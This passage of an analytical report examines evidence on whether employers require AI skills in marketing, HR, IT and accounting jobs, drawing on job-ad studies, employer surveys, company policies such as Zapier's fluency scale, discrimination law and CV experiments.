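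The larger of these figures are probably inflated. The classification counts targeting messages and looking for prospects as AI duties because the advertisement mentions AI somewhere, though marketers did both long before ChatGPT. It also counts ordinary coordination between departments as "teamwork with AI" (39.5%). The narrower categories are more informative. Checking AI output is part of fluency, but the closest category, responsibility for AI-generated content and decisions, appeared in only 8.2% of the advertisements that mentioned AI.

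Only four of the 319 advertisements were for entry-level jobs. The Poznań researchers attribute this to companies replacing junior marketers with AI, which conflicts with CXL's view that employers take beginners' AI skills for granted. The low count cannot support either explanation without a comparison group of marketing advertisements that do not mention AI.

Neither analysis separates required skills from preferred ones. Dynamic Business advises employers against vague wording in advertisements, such as "AI skills a plus". That phrase states only a preference, but a keyword count includes it.

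### HR staff

Indeed Hiring Lab found that HR advertisements often mention AI platforms and services without asking for AI skills. An HR specialist needs only AI literacy to work with purchased software that ranks applicants or answers employees' questions about leave, but a specialist who summarises exit interviews with a chat assistant needs fluency, because she has to work out for herself how to check the summaries.

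The five fastest-growing skills among HR professionals in LinkedIn's 2026 ranking are compliance, AI literacy, client prospecting, operational efficiency and data analytics, according to Whiteboard Advisors. Compliance and AI literacy may be growing together because companies that buy screening software must answer for how it treats applicants. Under Ontario's disclosure law, for example, somebody in HR must know whether the company uses AI to select staff. The ranking measures growth, so it doesn't show how common each skill is.

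PwC classes recruiters as professionalised because AI screens the CVs and leaves recruiters with harder work, such as negotiating contracts. If that is right, an employer gains little from a recruiter's own skill with AI tools, since that harder work depends on judgement and persuasion.

Ng's recruiters, who write their own code to screen CVs, are the counterexample. They have to turn their sense of a good candidate into rules and then check the results. This is harder than checking an accounting script, because a payment that a reconciliation script fails to match is still in the bank record, while nobody will notice a good candidate whom a script wrongly rejects unless the recruiter reads some of the rejected CVs. An employer who wants HR staff to build such tools therefore needs people who will look for errors, and that is difficult to establish from a line on a CV.

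### IT operations staff

Systems administrators, who run a company's servers, networks and user accounts, have long written scripts for repetitive jobs such as closing the accounts of people who leave. Employers asked them for light programming well before AI tools could do it. An AI agent can now write the scripts, which changes how much code administrators have to write and perhaps how much they have to understand.

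So far employers seem to be adding AI skills to their existing requirements. *AI job skills are expanding alongside demand for technical expertise* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Nurlan Musazade, in doctoral research at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, found newer AI skills listed alongside established programming and data skills in job advertisements. *ICT in Motion* (AI Workforce Consortium, 2025), an industry group's study of 50 technology and support jobs in the G7 countries, found a significant rise in requirements for technical AI skills.

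Lists of scarce skills are less useful for system administrators. Fierce Network's *New ICT jobs report reflects demand for more AI skills, experience* covers a report that named 14 skills for which qualified people can meet only about 30% of demand. They include prompt engineering and AI governance, but also the architecture of large language models. Such a list doesn't show which of the skills an employer would expect an administrator to have.

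PwC puts systems administrators among the democratised jobs where AI reduces the need for expertise most. It bases this classification on which tasks AI can take over, not on what employers write in advertisements. The number of skills that employers ask for in advertisements for democratised jobs has still risen by 33% since 2018, half the growth in professionalised jobs.

Employers may still care about AI skills in jobs that come to require less expertise. PwC's democratised group includes software developers, and some employers already reject developers who cannot code with AI. In a note on the economist David Autor's work, PwC compares such jobs to taxi driving. Once satellite navigation replaced knowledge of the roads, many more people could do the job and pay stagnated. Every driver now needs to follow a satnav, but the skill is so common that a taxi firm has little reason to test for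 it.

Systems administration will change in the same way only if supervising an agent turns out to be about as easy as following directions. That seems unlikely for now. A faulty script that runs on every server can stop a company's work for a day, whereas a wrong turn delays a passenger by a few minutes. Employers therefore have good reason to keep asking for people who can read the code.

### How many advertisements ask for light programming

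Nobody appears to have counted how many advertisements outside engineering ask applicants to build scripts or small tools. The closest evidence is the Poznań study, in which none of the 319 marketing advertisements listed working with AI agents among the duties. The true share is therefore very probably below 1%, using the rule of thumb for samples with no cases, which is to divide three by the sample size. But the study covered only the responsibilities in each advertisement, and an employer who wants a marketer to automate a weekly report may never use the word "agent". It was also published in March 2026, before much of this year's growth in AI mentions.

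Other figures aren't better substitutes. Mentions of agentic AI on SEEK nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, but Dynamic Business doesn't give the starting share. CXL's 21% figure for "automation" is too broad, because marketers have long used the word for software that sends scheduled emails.

### Two marketers who build their own tools

At some companies, staff outside engineering already build tools, whatever the advertisements ask for. Anthropic has published an account of how Austin Lau, one of its growth marketers, built two tools with Claude Code within about a week. He had never written code and had to search the web for how to open a terminal, the window in which users type commands. He installed Claude Code with the help of a colleague's guide for non-technical staff.

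Lau then built a plugin for Figma, the design program he used to prepare image advertisements. Each round needed ten or more versions in several shapes, and for each one he copied a frame, fetched a headline from a separate document and pasted it in. He described this to Claude Code in ordinary language, asked for a plugin that would do it, and pointed the agent to Figma's developer documentation. The agent researched how plugins work and what their limits are, then wrote a prototype that barely worked. After some troubleshooting, Lau had a plugin that combines one frame with a pasted list of headlines and produces all the versions at a click. The work took him between 45 minutes and an hour.

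His other tool writes copy for Google search advertisements, which need 15 headlines each and have strict length limits. Lau types a short command, and Claude Code prompts him for campaign data, existing copy and keywords. It drafts the text following his instructions on Anthropic's tone of voice, product facts and Google's recommended practice. He revises the drafts with the agent, often over several rounds. Claude Code then puts the headlines and four descriptions per advertisement into a file, which is reviewed manually before being uploaded to Google.

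Anthropic says an advertisement that used to take 30 minutes now takes 30 seconds. It also says the plugin saves nearly 30 minutes on each large batch of images. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a batch of ten at 30 minutes each would have taken five hours. The batch figure is more plausible for copying and pasting. Even at that rate, a plugin that took an hour to build would save that much time after about two batches. The 30 seconds can only cover the mechanical step, because somebody still has to write and judge the headlines. Anthropic sells Claude Code and does not explain how the work was timed.

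Lau tells other marketers that they only need to explain their problem clearly, but he also knew which step was wasting his time, what a finished set of images should look like and which messages appeal to Anthropic's customers. He had examples that the company's copywriters had helped to write, too. The only technical knowledge in his account is that Figma publishes instructions for developers and that the agent could use them. The rest is domain expertise and persistence, which an employer can look for without mentioning AI.

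The two tools needed different checks. A marketer can see a misplaced headline by looking at the image, and software counts characters more reliably than people do. Only someone who knows the product and its buyers can judge whether a headline promises something the product doesn't do or strikes the wrong tone.

Anthropic would have rejected Lau if it had required light programming when it hired him, yet he would have met the requirement a week after he started to learn. That suggests employers would do better to teach the skill than to screen for it. But Lau worked among the people who make the tool, and he describes his curiosity as close to stubbornness. A new recruit at a small accountancy firm would have less help. His case is also no evidence of how often non-engineers fail, which usage records can measure better.

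In *Head of Product Marketing at SaaS startup on automating product marketing*, Asplund interviewed the only marketer at a startup that serves retailers. She uses Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, to send her colleagues a weekly industry update and to find retailers that are hiring senior staff to work on search, since these are promising sales leads. To guard against invented vacancies, she asks for a link to each one, even if it has closed, and checks some of the links herself. Because Cowork keeps no memory between sessions, she maintains a file that describes her role, the brand and the company's goals.

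Her checks have caught errors that a newcomer could have missed. Cowork drafted a summer calendar of social media posts, some of which warned readers against relying on AI to write their content, even though her employer's product uses AI to write content for customers. She asked where the idea came from and found that the source was a Reddit post. When she uses the tools to anonymize a customer's screenshot, they overlook the customer's name in the web address. She reviews almost everything that customers will see but lets short internal updates go out unreviewed. She also advises people not to build an agent for a task they have never done by hand.

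That advice is a good argument for hiring on domain expertise first, at least in marketing. The accounting and HR examples are weaker evidence. Ng's finance team and recruiters, and Anthropic's accountant with the reconciliation script, are all examples from people who sell courses or software, and none includes a comparable list of what went wrong.

### Basic skills and technical ones

Workday (2026), which sells HR and finance software, released a global workforce report in October 2026. According to Walla's *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים. עכשיו המעסיקים כבר רוצים משהו אחר* (2026) ("Everyone has learned to write prompts. Now employers want something else"), the report found that demand for basic AI skills in job advertisements had fallen by 25% within months, while demand for people who can really work with AI had jumped. The finding attracted attention because it seemed to show employers raising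 their requirements.

Workday makes a different distinction, between everyday AI skills and technical ones, and describes people with technical skills as experts who produce AI capabilities for the rest of the company. It warns that employers who hire more of these experts but neglect everyday skills and training may lack the staff to turn the technology into business value. So the growth probably reflects demand for specialists, and is weak evidence of whether employers want accountants or marketers to build tools. Workday also calls the findings "early, directional signals" from advertisements in four industries.

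Evidence from freelance work points the other way. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that AI work on its freelancing site is now less about building AI tools than about using them in established fields such as video editing and web design. Upwork counts awarded contracts, which are better evidence than advertisements of what clients will pay for. But its clients mostly want a particular piece of work done, which may have little to do with what they ask of permanent staff.

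The 25% drop in demand for basic skills within months may be seasonal. Workday warns that some companies' hiring for AI literacy jumps when a new budget arrives and then fades with each quarter. If many employers follow that pattern, a drop of this size would be normal in any year. CIO Dive reports, using LinkedIn data, that demand for AI literacy has risen over a full year.

Employers may also care more about other skills. In a joint report by Indeed and the course company Udemy, covered in Entrepreneur's *Racing to Learn AI?*, employers put much more weight on communication and leadership than on AI. PwC found something similar in US entry-level jobs. In those most exposed to AI, 52% of newly required skills were ones that employers used to ask only of senior staff, such as people management, compared with 7% in the least exposed. That may be a bigger change for a junior analyst or marketer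 than having to use a chat assistant.

There is some evidence from outside the four occupations that employers no longer mention AI skills they take for granted. In *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 15.3 million advertisements in Singapore and the United States to compare seven finance and manufacturing jobs before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share of advertisements listing AI or machine learning as a skill fell for several of the jobs, including risk manager. The researchers suggest that employers no longer need to name AI because it has become part of the specialist software these workers already use.

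Employers who expected AI skills without listing them would produce this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues counted only the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning", so an employer who replaced either with a product name would appear to have dropped the requirement. In a risk manager's advertisement, "machine learning" may also have meant building statistical models, a specialist skill that was never a general expectation.

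## What employers say and how they test applicants

Employers say they want AI skills far more often than they mention them in job advertisements. In June 2026, 74% of the US employers in a ZipRecruiter survey called AI skills a strong advantage or a requirement, while 5.9% of US advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI. Some of the gap comes from the surveys' samples and questions. The rest could reflect requirements that employers leave out of advertisements but check for in interviews and tests.

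### Surveys of employers

The 74% comes from ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026), an online survey of more than 1,000 US recruiters and hiring managers. That figure includes any employer that values AI skills for at least some roles, such as a hospital that wants them only in its data analysts. 13% of employers required AI skills for every role. Half expected candidates to be practical or advanced users already.

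A third of the respondents worked for businesses with more than 5,000 employees, and 92% reported some use of AI at their company. The answers are therefore weak evidence about small firms that have not adopted AI.

ZipRecruiter published a second employer report in November. Tilo reports that 41% of employers said they pay extra for AI skills, rising to 75% in information and technology. The share using skills tests rose to 48% from 38% a year earlier, but that figure appears to cover tests of any skill, including ordinary bookkeeping exercises. Critical thinking was the skill employers most often said candidates lack, at 44%. AI fluency requires critical thinking to check a tool's output, but employers may have had other parts of the job in mind. Tilo gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, so the 41% may include employers that pay extra to only a single machine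 learning engineer.

HiBob, which sells HR software, surveyed business leaders in Britain who are responsible for hiring AI talent. According to The Global Recruiter's *Businesses race to make AI a workplace requirement* (2026), 77% of them expect AI proficiency to become a baseline requirement across most non-technical roles within two years. Their date of summer 2028 is close to Ng's, and the forecast implies that the baseline does not exist yet. Because these leaders already recruit for AI skills, they are more likely than most to expect such a requirement.

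The highest figure comes from TestGorilla, which sells tests for screening applicants. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Fluency is Now Crucial for Hiring Managers*, reports that 95% of the company's respondents list AI fluency as a hiring requirement, and that 53% of hiring managers prefer a candidate with high AI fluency to one with deep domain expertise. But 37% of organisations require only awareness of the tools, which is closer to AI literacy than to fluency.

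Of the managers who prefer fluency to domain expertise, 59% say they have made a bad AI hire. Without the same figure for managers who favour domain expertise, it is unclear which group hires better.

Between January and May, GMAC, which runs the GMAT business school entrance test, surveyed more than 620 recruiters and hiring managers about business graduates for its *2026 Corporate Recruiters Survey Report* (2026). Technology, AI and data analysis skills gained the most importance over the year, but communication and adaptability rose to the top of the ranking, above AI skills.

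### Why intentions overstate practice

CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* reports that more than 60% of the companies surveyed by Payscale, which sells pay data, had updated their job listings to show that they want AI skills. That figure doesn't measure the share of vacancies that ask applicants for AI skills, since a company that changed one listing out of fifty presumably counts as much as one that changed all fifty.

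ZipRecruiter's 13% is harder to reconcile with job advertisements. If 13% of employers required AI skills for every role and placed a proportionate share of all advertisements, at least 13% of advertised jobs would require those skills. Yet AI appeared in 5.9% of advertisements on Indeed that month, and AI-related roles made up 7.4% of jobs on ZipRecruiter's own site in October. Either these employers place few advertisements, or they leave the requirement out, or they use "required" loosely.

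Employers can also say in a survey that they value AI skills without having to turn away a good accountant who lacks them. In HiBob's British survey, 97% of respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for at least one AI capability, but only 31% of the same respondents consider AI skills when they set pay. In the United States, *Workers feared AI would kill jobs. Instead, it could boost their paychecks* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that 72% of employers told the recruitment firm Robert Half they would pay more for AI skills, compared with the 41% who told ZipRecruiter that they do. The two American surveys asked different employers, so the 31-point difference is only a rough guide.

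The Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, in which 66% of leaders said they would not hire someone without AI skills, has the same weakness. It recorded only what leaders say they would do, which is weaker evidence than whom they hired. Ticong relies on such findings in *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds* to conclude that AI skills now work as an early screen across roles.

Indeed Hiring Lab raised the possibility that some companies whose job advertisements mention AI without a clear purpose have not worked out what they want. A manager at such a company could truthfully say in a survey that AI skills are essential and then hire on other grounds, because the company has nothing specific to test for.

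### Rules for staff and rules for applicants

Written company rules are better evidence than surveys, but the best-known one covers current staff rather than applicants. In spring 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping platform Shopify, told staff that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation. He published the memo because it was leaking. It requires project teams to explore AI in the prototype phase, adds questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews, and applies to everyone, including executives. Lütke wrote that staff were welcome to try opting out of learning AI, but that he did not expect it to work.

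Lütke also told teams to show why AI cannot do the work before asking for more people. *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can't do jobs* (Nolan, 2025) described the memo as a sign that AI skills were becoming a core job requirement. That is right for existing staff, but the memo sets no test for applicants, and the headcount rule affects how many vacancies Shopify creates, not who fills them. An accountant who joined without AI skills would have to learn them on the job, and Lütke expected employees to direct that learning themselves.

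*From AI-friendly to AI-first* (St.Dic, 2025) announced in May 2025 that every new hire at Zapier, whatever the job, must meet a minimum standard of AI fluency. At first the standard was mostly about attitude: curiosity, a willingness to experiment and some thought about how AI could help. Zapier revised its skills tests for technical roles first and for other departments later. Performance reviews included separate expectations for existing staff.

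By then 97% of Zapier's staff used AI in their daily work, so the company was asking applicants to do what almost all its employees already did. A firm where a third of staff use AI would struggle to justify the same rule, since most of its own employees wouldn't meet it.

The 2026 standard is much harder to meet, and in some departments it includes light programming. The minimum for HR staff is to have connected AI tools to recurring work, for example by feeding automatic summaries into team updates. One of Zapier's examples for lawyers is an agent that reviews partners' terms. The minimum for finance staff is to use AI for forecasting, reporting and the monthly close, and to build repeatable workflows. Automating reconciliations is one level higher, so the accountant with the bank-matching script would exceed the minimum.

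Zapier, however, sells automation software and teaches every new employee to use it as well as its most skilled customers. Its rule is like a spreadsheet company requiring spreadsheet skills, and is weak evidence of what an ordinary accountancy firm will require.

### Rules that companies have dropped

Several companies that measured how much their staff use AI have since stopped. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced in April 2025 that performance reviews would consider AI use. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports that he had dropped the measure within a year. Employees had asked whether they were supposed to use AI for its own sake, according to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*. Von Ahn now says staff should do their jobs as well as possible, which often but not always involves AI.

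Amazon closed a leaderboard that ranked staff by their use of AI tools. The company said the ranking had achieved its purpose, but employees told 404 Media that it was easy to cheat and encouraged waste. One said they had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told staff that heavy use would not count in their reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several feared that managers were watching anyway.

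A Meta employee built a similar ranking of about 85,000 workers by how many tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, each had used. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. That is far more than anyone could read, so such a count mostly measures how long people leave agents running.

Meta also used AI adoption in performance reviews until September 2026. Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026) reports that new guidance removed references to AI use and the label "AI Native", and that Meta separately told engineers that token counts would not affect their grades. About two dozen employees had sued in July over the company's May layoffs. They allege that people on medical or parental leave were disadvantaged because they could not use the tools while away. Meta denies this.

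These reversals don't show that the companies care less about fluency. Meta's new guidance says that results "can be supported by AI or other means". If AI makes people more productive, reviews based on results will reward fluent staff even if fluency isn't a criterion. Similarly, an employer that can judge an applicant's work directly has less reason to ask how the applicant produced it.

### How Zapier would assess an HR applicant

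Zapier rates applicants at each stage of hiring on a published four-level scale of AI fluency, and the minimum is the second level, "Capable". Its examples of that level for recruiters in 2025 and for HR staff in 2026 show how far the minimum has moved.

| Level | Recruiters, May 2025 | HR staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Reads CVs one by one and schedules interviews by hand | Does pay modelling or workforce analysis by hand without having tried AI, or blocks the team's experiments |
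| Capable | Drafts interview guides and summarises panel feedback with ChatGPT, and can explain privacy limits | Uses AI daily with prompt templates refined each cycle, and has connected AI tools to recurring work |
| Adoptive | Screens CVs with AI, checks for bias and produces shortlists three times as fast | Has automated a core process, such as onboarding, and compared it with the manual version |
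| Transformative | Cuts the time to hire by 30% and shapes company policy on ethical AI in hiring | Has closed an old programme and rebuilt it around AI agents |

A hypothetical applicant, an HR specialist, uses a chat assistant to draft interview guides and summarise interviewers' notes on each candidate. She removes names first.

**Self-report.** Zapier's 2025 application form had an optional question about how the applicant uses AI. Such a question is easy to ask, but applicants could exaggerate or let an AI tool write the answer. In ZipRecruiter's June survey, only 24% of employers said they can almost always tell when an applicant has used AI. AIEH, an unsigned website on hiring assessment, warns that casual questions like this mostly measure how well people present themselves. Zapier's guide for individuals tells people rating themselves on the scale that it isn't a pass/fail test,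 which is sensible advice for learning but doesn't help employers decide whom to reject.

**Interview questions.** In the first interview, Zapier may ask an applicant for an example of a process she has built with AI. A detailed example is harder to invent than a general claim, especially if the interviewer asks what went wrong. Zapier's *HR-led AI transformation work kit* tells interviewers to look for real examples, however simple, and to treat vague curiosity as a sign of the lowest level. Other employers ask harder questions. A hiring manager quoted by Growth Unhinged, a newsletter about company growth, asks applicants what they have rebuilt from scratch because of AI, when they realised that AI had made a workflow or role obsolete, and what they would have a full-time AI engineer build.

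These questions favour people whose previous employers let them experiment with AI tools. If our applicant comes from a hospital that bans chat assistants to protect patients' data, she may have little to describe, no matter how quickly she would learn.

**The graded scale.** The interviewers then match her examples to the levels. Her habits would have met the May 2025 minimum almost word for word, but they would probably fail the March 2026 one, since drafting and summarising on request leave the process unchanged. To pass, she would need something like a saved prompt for each type of job, which she revises after every hiring round, and summaries that go automatically into her team's weekly update. Zapier also asks what she has tried and abandoned, because it thinks progress predicts the next six months better than her current level does.

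Finally, Zapier gives applicants a live task and watches how they prompt the AI, challenge its answers and adapt. A suitable task might be to explain why people leave a company, based on 20 anonymous exit interviews. If the AI's summary attributes the departures to pay, a fluent applicant asks for the passages behind that conclusion, finds that several people complained mainly about a manager, and corrects the summary. This is the only step that directly tests whether applicants check the AI's output.

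Zapier prefers a rough result with good reasoning to a polished one that doesn't show the process. That makes it harder to pass with a borrowed prompt, but it could penalise an applicant who writes one precise instruction and checks the result silently. A live task also tests domain expertise along with AI fluency. For example, an applicant who has conducted exit interviews knows that people often give pay as a polite reason for leaving. An employer that wants the work done well may not mind this overlap, but one deciding whether to train the applicant in AI or in HR would need a second task without the tool.

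The 2025 version of the scale gave its lowest rating to people who were sceptical about AI's value, including an engineer who calls coding assistants "too risky". *The Problem With "AI Fluency"*, a newsletter essay, objects that such a person may understand AI well and reject it for a particular task because it is inaccurate or legally risky. The objection is strong in HR, because the 2025 scale marked reading CVs one by one as unacceptable, and that is also how recruiters find good candidates whom software has wrongly rejected.

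Zapier has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. In its 2026 examples for HR, it faults scepticism that is "untested, not informed", and it now assesses accountability separately. But an applicant who has tested AI thoroughly and decided against it for most of her work would still fail, because Zapier's minimum standard now requires using AI in the core of the job.

### Whether the tests predict performance

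An employer has good reason to use a test if people who score higher later do the job better. To check, it would test all applicants, hide the scores from hiring decision-makers and from the managers who later rate the new hires, and compare the new hires' scores with their performance after a year or so. There appears to be no published study of this kind for AI fluency. AIEH says the skill is too new to have the broad evidence that supports tests of general cognitive ability.

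*How a week-long hackathon transformed Zapier's AI culture* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that Zapier studied how the top performers in each department use AI and built its tests around those uses. This is a reasonable starting point and makes the tests realistic, but it doesn't show that the tests identify good employees. Average performers may use AI in the same ways, or the top performers may already have been the best before they had AI.

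Zapier also cites Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* to support watching how applicants refine and question a tool's answers, but the study did not measure job performance.

Zapier could not easily check whether its test predicts job performance, because it hires only people who pass and cannot observe the work of those it rejects. According to Montgomery, it also updates its criteria every six months, so they would have changed twice by the time it had a year of performance data. Frequent revision makes sense while the tools change so fast, but it means that Zapier sets each new minimum by judgement.

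Sellers of AI-generated candidate scores often report that high-scoring candidates advance further in the hiring process. TestGorilla, which sells tests itself, also points out that if recruiters see the scores before they decide, the pattern shows only that the scores influence recruiters. It adds that almost nobody has data linking scores to what happened after candidates were hired. TestGorilla has little to gain from this admission, which makes it more credible than the company's survey figures.

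Without such evidence, a live task is easier to defend than an interview about past AI use, since it at least resembles the work. Neither method justifies rejecting an otherwise excellent accountant for missing a strict cut-off.

### When the law requires a reason

A fluency requirement may exclude older or disabled applicants more often than others. Whether the employer must then show that the requirement relates to the job depends on the country and, in the United States, on whether the claim is about age or disability.

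American law on job-relatedness goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma, which disproportionately excluded Black workers, because the company had not shown that the diploma was related to job performance. Similarly, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from using a test or criterion that screens out disabled people unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Act also protects a single individual whom the criterion screens out, so an applicant does not need statistics. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, such as letting a blind applicant do the live task with a tool that works with her screen reader.

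Older applicants have much weaker protection. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers people aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted that workers can challenge a neutral policy that disadvantages older people more, but the employer wins if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if it cannot prove business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have held that outside applicants cannot bring this kind of claim. In one of the cases, *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job whose advertisement set a maximum of seven years' experience. In Illinois, where that ruling applies, a 58-year-old accountant applying for a job could use the federal Act to challenge an AI fluency test only if the employer had intended to exclude older people. Some states, including California, give applicants more protection.

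President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases that rest on a policy's unequal effects. The order does not stop applicants from suing on their own.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 makes a criterion unlawful if it puts an age group or people with a particular disability at a disadvantage, unless the employer shows that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Applicants have the same protection as staff, and disabled applicants are also entitled to reasonable adjustments. The European Union's employment equality directive (2000) has a similar test, which requires the means to be appropriate and necessary.

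The closest British precedent is *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). The force made a law degree a condition of the top grade for its legal advisers when one of them, Terence Homer, was 61. He was due to retire at 65, too soon to finish a part-time degree. The Supreme Court held that the condition put people of his age at a disadvantage and sent the case back to a tribunal to decide whether the police could justify it.

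AI fluency takes much less time to acquire than a law degree, so an older applicant would find it harder to show that the requirement is out of reach. It would also be harder for the employer to show that it could not teach the skill. Zapier reported that weekly AI use rose from just under 10% of staff to over 50% after it stopped normal work for a week so that everyone could build something. Those figures measure use, not fluency, but a tribunal could reasonably ask why the employer can't give a new recruit a similar week. The employer's answer would be stronger if it could show that useful skill takes months of practice.

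How an employer tests applicants also affects its legal position. A test that asks applicants to show months of progress with AI disadvantages people who have been off work with a long illness. Former Meta employees allege that the company's usage figures had a similar effect. A live task in which everyone uses the same tool and materials avoids most of this problem.

Vague AI requirements are the hardest to defend. Fisher Phillips, an American employment law firm, points out that people who plan holidays with ChatGPT and people who automate workflows with AI both count as AI users. A company that rejects accountants for lacking "AI literacy" would first have to explain what it meant by the term, whereas one that asks them to reconcile a sample month with an AI tool can point to the part of the job that the test represents.

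## Experiments with applicants' CVs

To test whether an accountant without AI skills gets fewer interviews than an equally good one who has them, researchers write the CVs themselves, or match applicants closely, so that only the AI skills differ. Employers' statements don't show this. Records of real applicants can't show it either, because people who list AI skills may also be more motivated or adaptable, or have had access to elite universities, as Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) point out in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*.

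In a conjoint experiment, recruiters choose between made-up candidates whose features the researchers vary at random. This is cheap and lets researchers test many variations, but the choices have no real consequences. In a correspondence study, researchers send applications to real vacancies and count the replies. These are real decisions, but most applications get no reply, so detecting a small effect takes many applications.

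### Choosing between two made-up candidates

In August and September 2025, Stephany and colleagues recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Just over half were British and most of the others were American. Each read a job description for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, then picked one candidate to interview from each of 10 to 15 pairs of CVs. They made 22,195 choices in total.

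One candidate in each pair received one of five treatments: no AI skills, AI skills claimed without a certificate, or an AI certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company. For office assistants, the skills included automating workflows with Zapier and using AI to schedule meetings. None of the job descriptions mentioned AI.

If recruiters had been indifferent to AI skills, they would have chosen each candidate in an otherwise equal pair half the time. They chose candidates with a company certificate 62% of the time. Stephany and colleagues estimate the overall gain at about 8 to 15 percentage points. It was largest for software engineers, whom recruiters chose 60–72% of the time depending on the treatment, compared with 55–60% for office assistants. Graphic designers who only claimed AI skills gained almost nothing.

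At a win rate of 62%, recruiters still preferred the candidate without AI skills in 38% of pairs. If AI skills were a baseline requirement, that candidate would almost never beat an equally qualified rival who had them. The forced choice probably exaggerates the preference too, because a real employer could invite both candidates, while a recruiter in the experiment who sees little difference between them must pick one, and even a slight preference for AI skills then decides the choice.

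After recruiters had chosen between applicants, the researchers asked what had influenced them. Only 34% of those who answered mentioned AI. Among those who did, 64% saw AI skills as an advantage and 31% as a drawback. Opinion on graphic designers was much more evenly split, with 49% positive and 44% negative. One recruiter avoided every applicant who mentioned AI, preferring a designer who could work "without needing to rely on AI". Another, commenting on office assistants, said that people who rely on AI lose their critical thinking.

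The advantage of having AI skills depended heavily on how often the recruiters used AI themselves. Those who used it daily or weekly chose the software engineer with AI skills nearly 75% of the time. Those who used it monthly or less chose the AI-skilled candidate only 50–55% of the time, whatever the job. An applicant's AI skills may matter a lot or not at all, depending on who reads the CV. Two-thirds of the recruiters in the sample used AI at least weekly. If people who take online surveys use AI more than typical HR staff do, the experiment overstates the advantage.

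The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the study. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, which issues one of the certificates tested. However, the LinkedIn certificate did worse than a plain claim in several comparisons, a result that does not favor Microsoft. The choice of jobs is a bigger limitation here, because none was in marketing, HR or accounting. The closest was office assistant.

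### What a certificate adds

In the experiment, certificates did only slightly better than claimed skills for candidates who matched their rivals in age and education, and chance could explain most of the differences. This gives little support to what economic theory suggests, which is that recruiters should trust a certificate more because it takes some effort and an employer can verify it, whereas anyone can type "prompt engineering" into a CV.

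When Stephany and colleagues asked recruiters directly, 86% rated years of relevant experience as very or extremely valuable. For relevant AI skills, 51% did so, and for short online certificates, between 34% and 41% did, depending on the issuer.

One likely reason is that the candidates who made plain claims described using AI at work as well as listing AI skills. In a sample CV, an administrative assistant had automated scheduling and drafted official communications with AI. A recruiter could reasonably take that as better evidence than a certificate for finishing a course.

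Stephany and colleagues report an important exception for office assistants without a degree, whose chance of an invitation rose by up to 25 percentage points if they had a university certificate in AI rather than no AI skills. They conclude that the certificate can partly substitute for the missing degree.

The university certificate had only a small advantage over a plain claim of AI skills. In the regression, the certificate multiplied the odds of being chosen by 2.8 and the claim multiplied them by 2.5. If the certificate raised the chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points, the claim raised it by about 23. The paper reports this difference as significant, but it is smaller than the margin of error on either estimate. Company and LinkedIn certificates did worse than the plain claim for the same group of applicants. An office assistant without a degree has good reason to put AI skills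 on her CV, but the experiment gives her little reason to pay for a certificate first.

### Older applicants and those without degrees

Some pairs compared a candidate aged about 60 with one aged about 32 who had similar experience. Without AI skills, the older candidate was preferred only about 30% of the time in graphic design, 35% in office work and 38% in software engineering. The gap narrowed considerably when only the older candidate had AI skills, though designers gained least. Older office assistants with certificates were preferred close to half the time. For older software engineers with certificates, the paper gives 44–50% in one place and 50–55% in another, so the skills offset their age either mostly or fully.

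AI skills also helped applicants with less education in all three jobs, even though some of their better-educated rivals had a certificate in something else, such as project management. Recruiters were therefore responding to more than the presence of an extra qualification.

But the favoured candidate in these pairs never had AI skills. The experiment compared a 60-year-old who uses AI with a 32-year-old who doesn't, not two applicants who both use it. If AI fluency became a baseline, the older applicant would probably return to the original disadvantage, because AI skills can make up for age only while they are scarce.

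The sample CVs also state the candidate's age at the top, which is rare on British and American CVs. Recruiters may have reacted more strongly to "Age: 61" than they would have to a graduation date, so the size of the age penalty is uncertain.

### Real vacancies in 2021

For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to real entry-level vacancies in the United Kingdom between March and November 2021, one to each company. All the applicants had a master's degree and a year's experience. About half of the CVs also listed an online course in AI and AI skills such as machine learning or IBM Watson, an AI system that predates ChatGPT.

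Employers invited 8.8% of the applicants with AI skills to an interview and 7.3% of those without. The overall difference was not statistically significant, either for interviews or for positive replies of any kind, such as a request to call back. The table gives the percentage of applications that succeeded.

| Job function | Interview, with AI skills | Interview, without | Any positive reply, with AI skills | Any positive reply, without |
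|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| HR | 9.1 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Marketing | 16.0 | 7.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| IT | 5.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Engineering | 10.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
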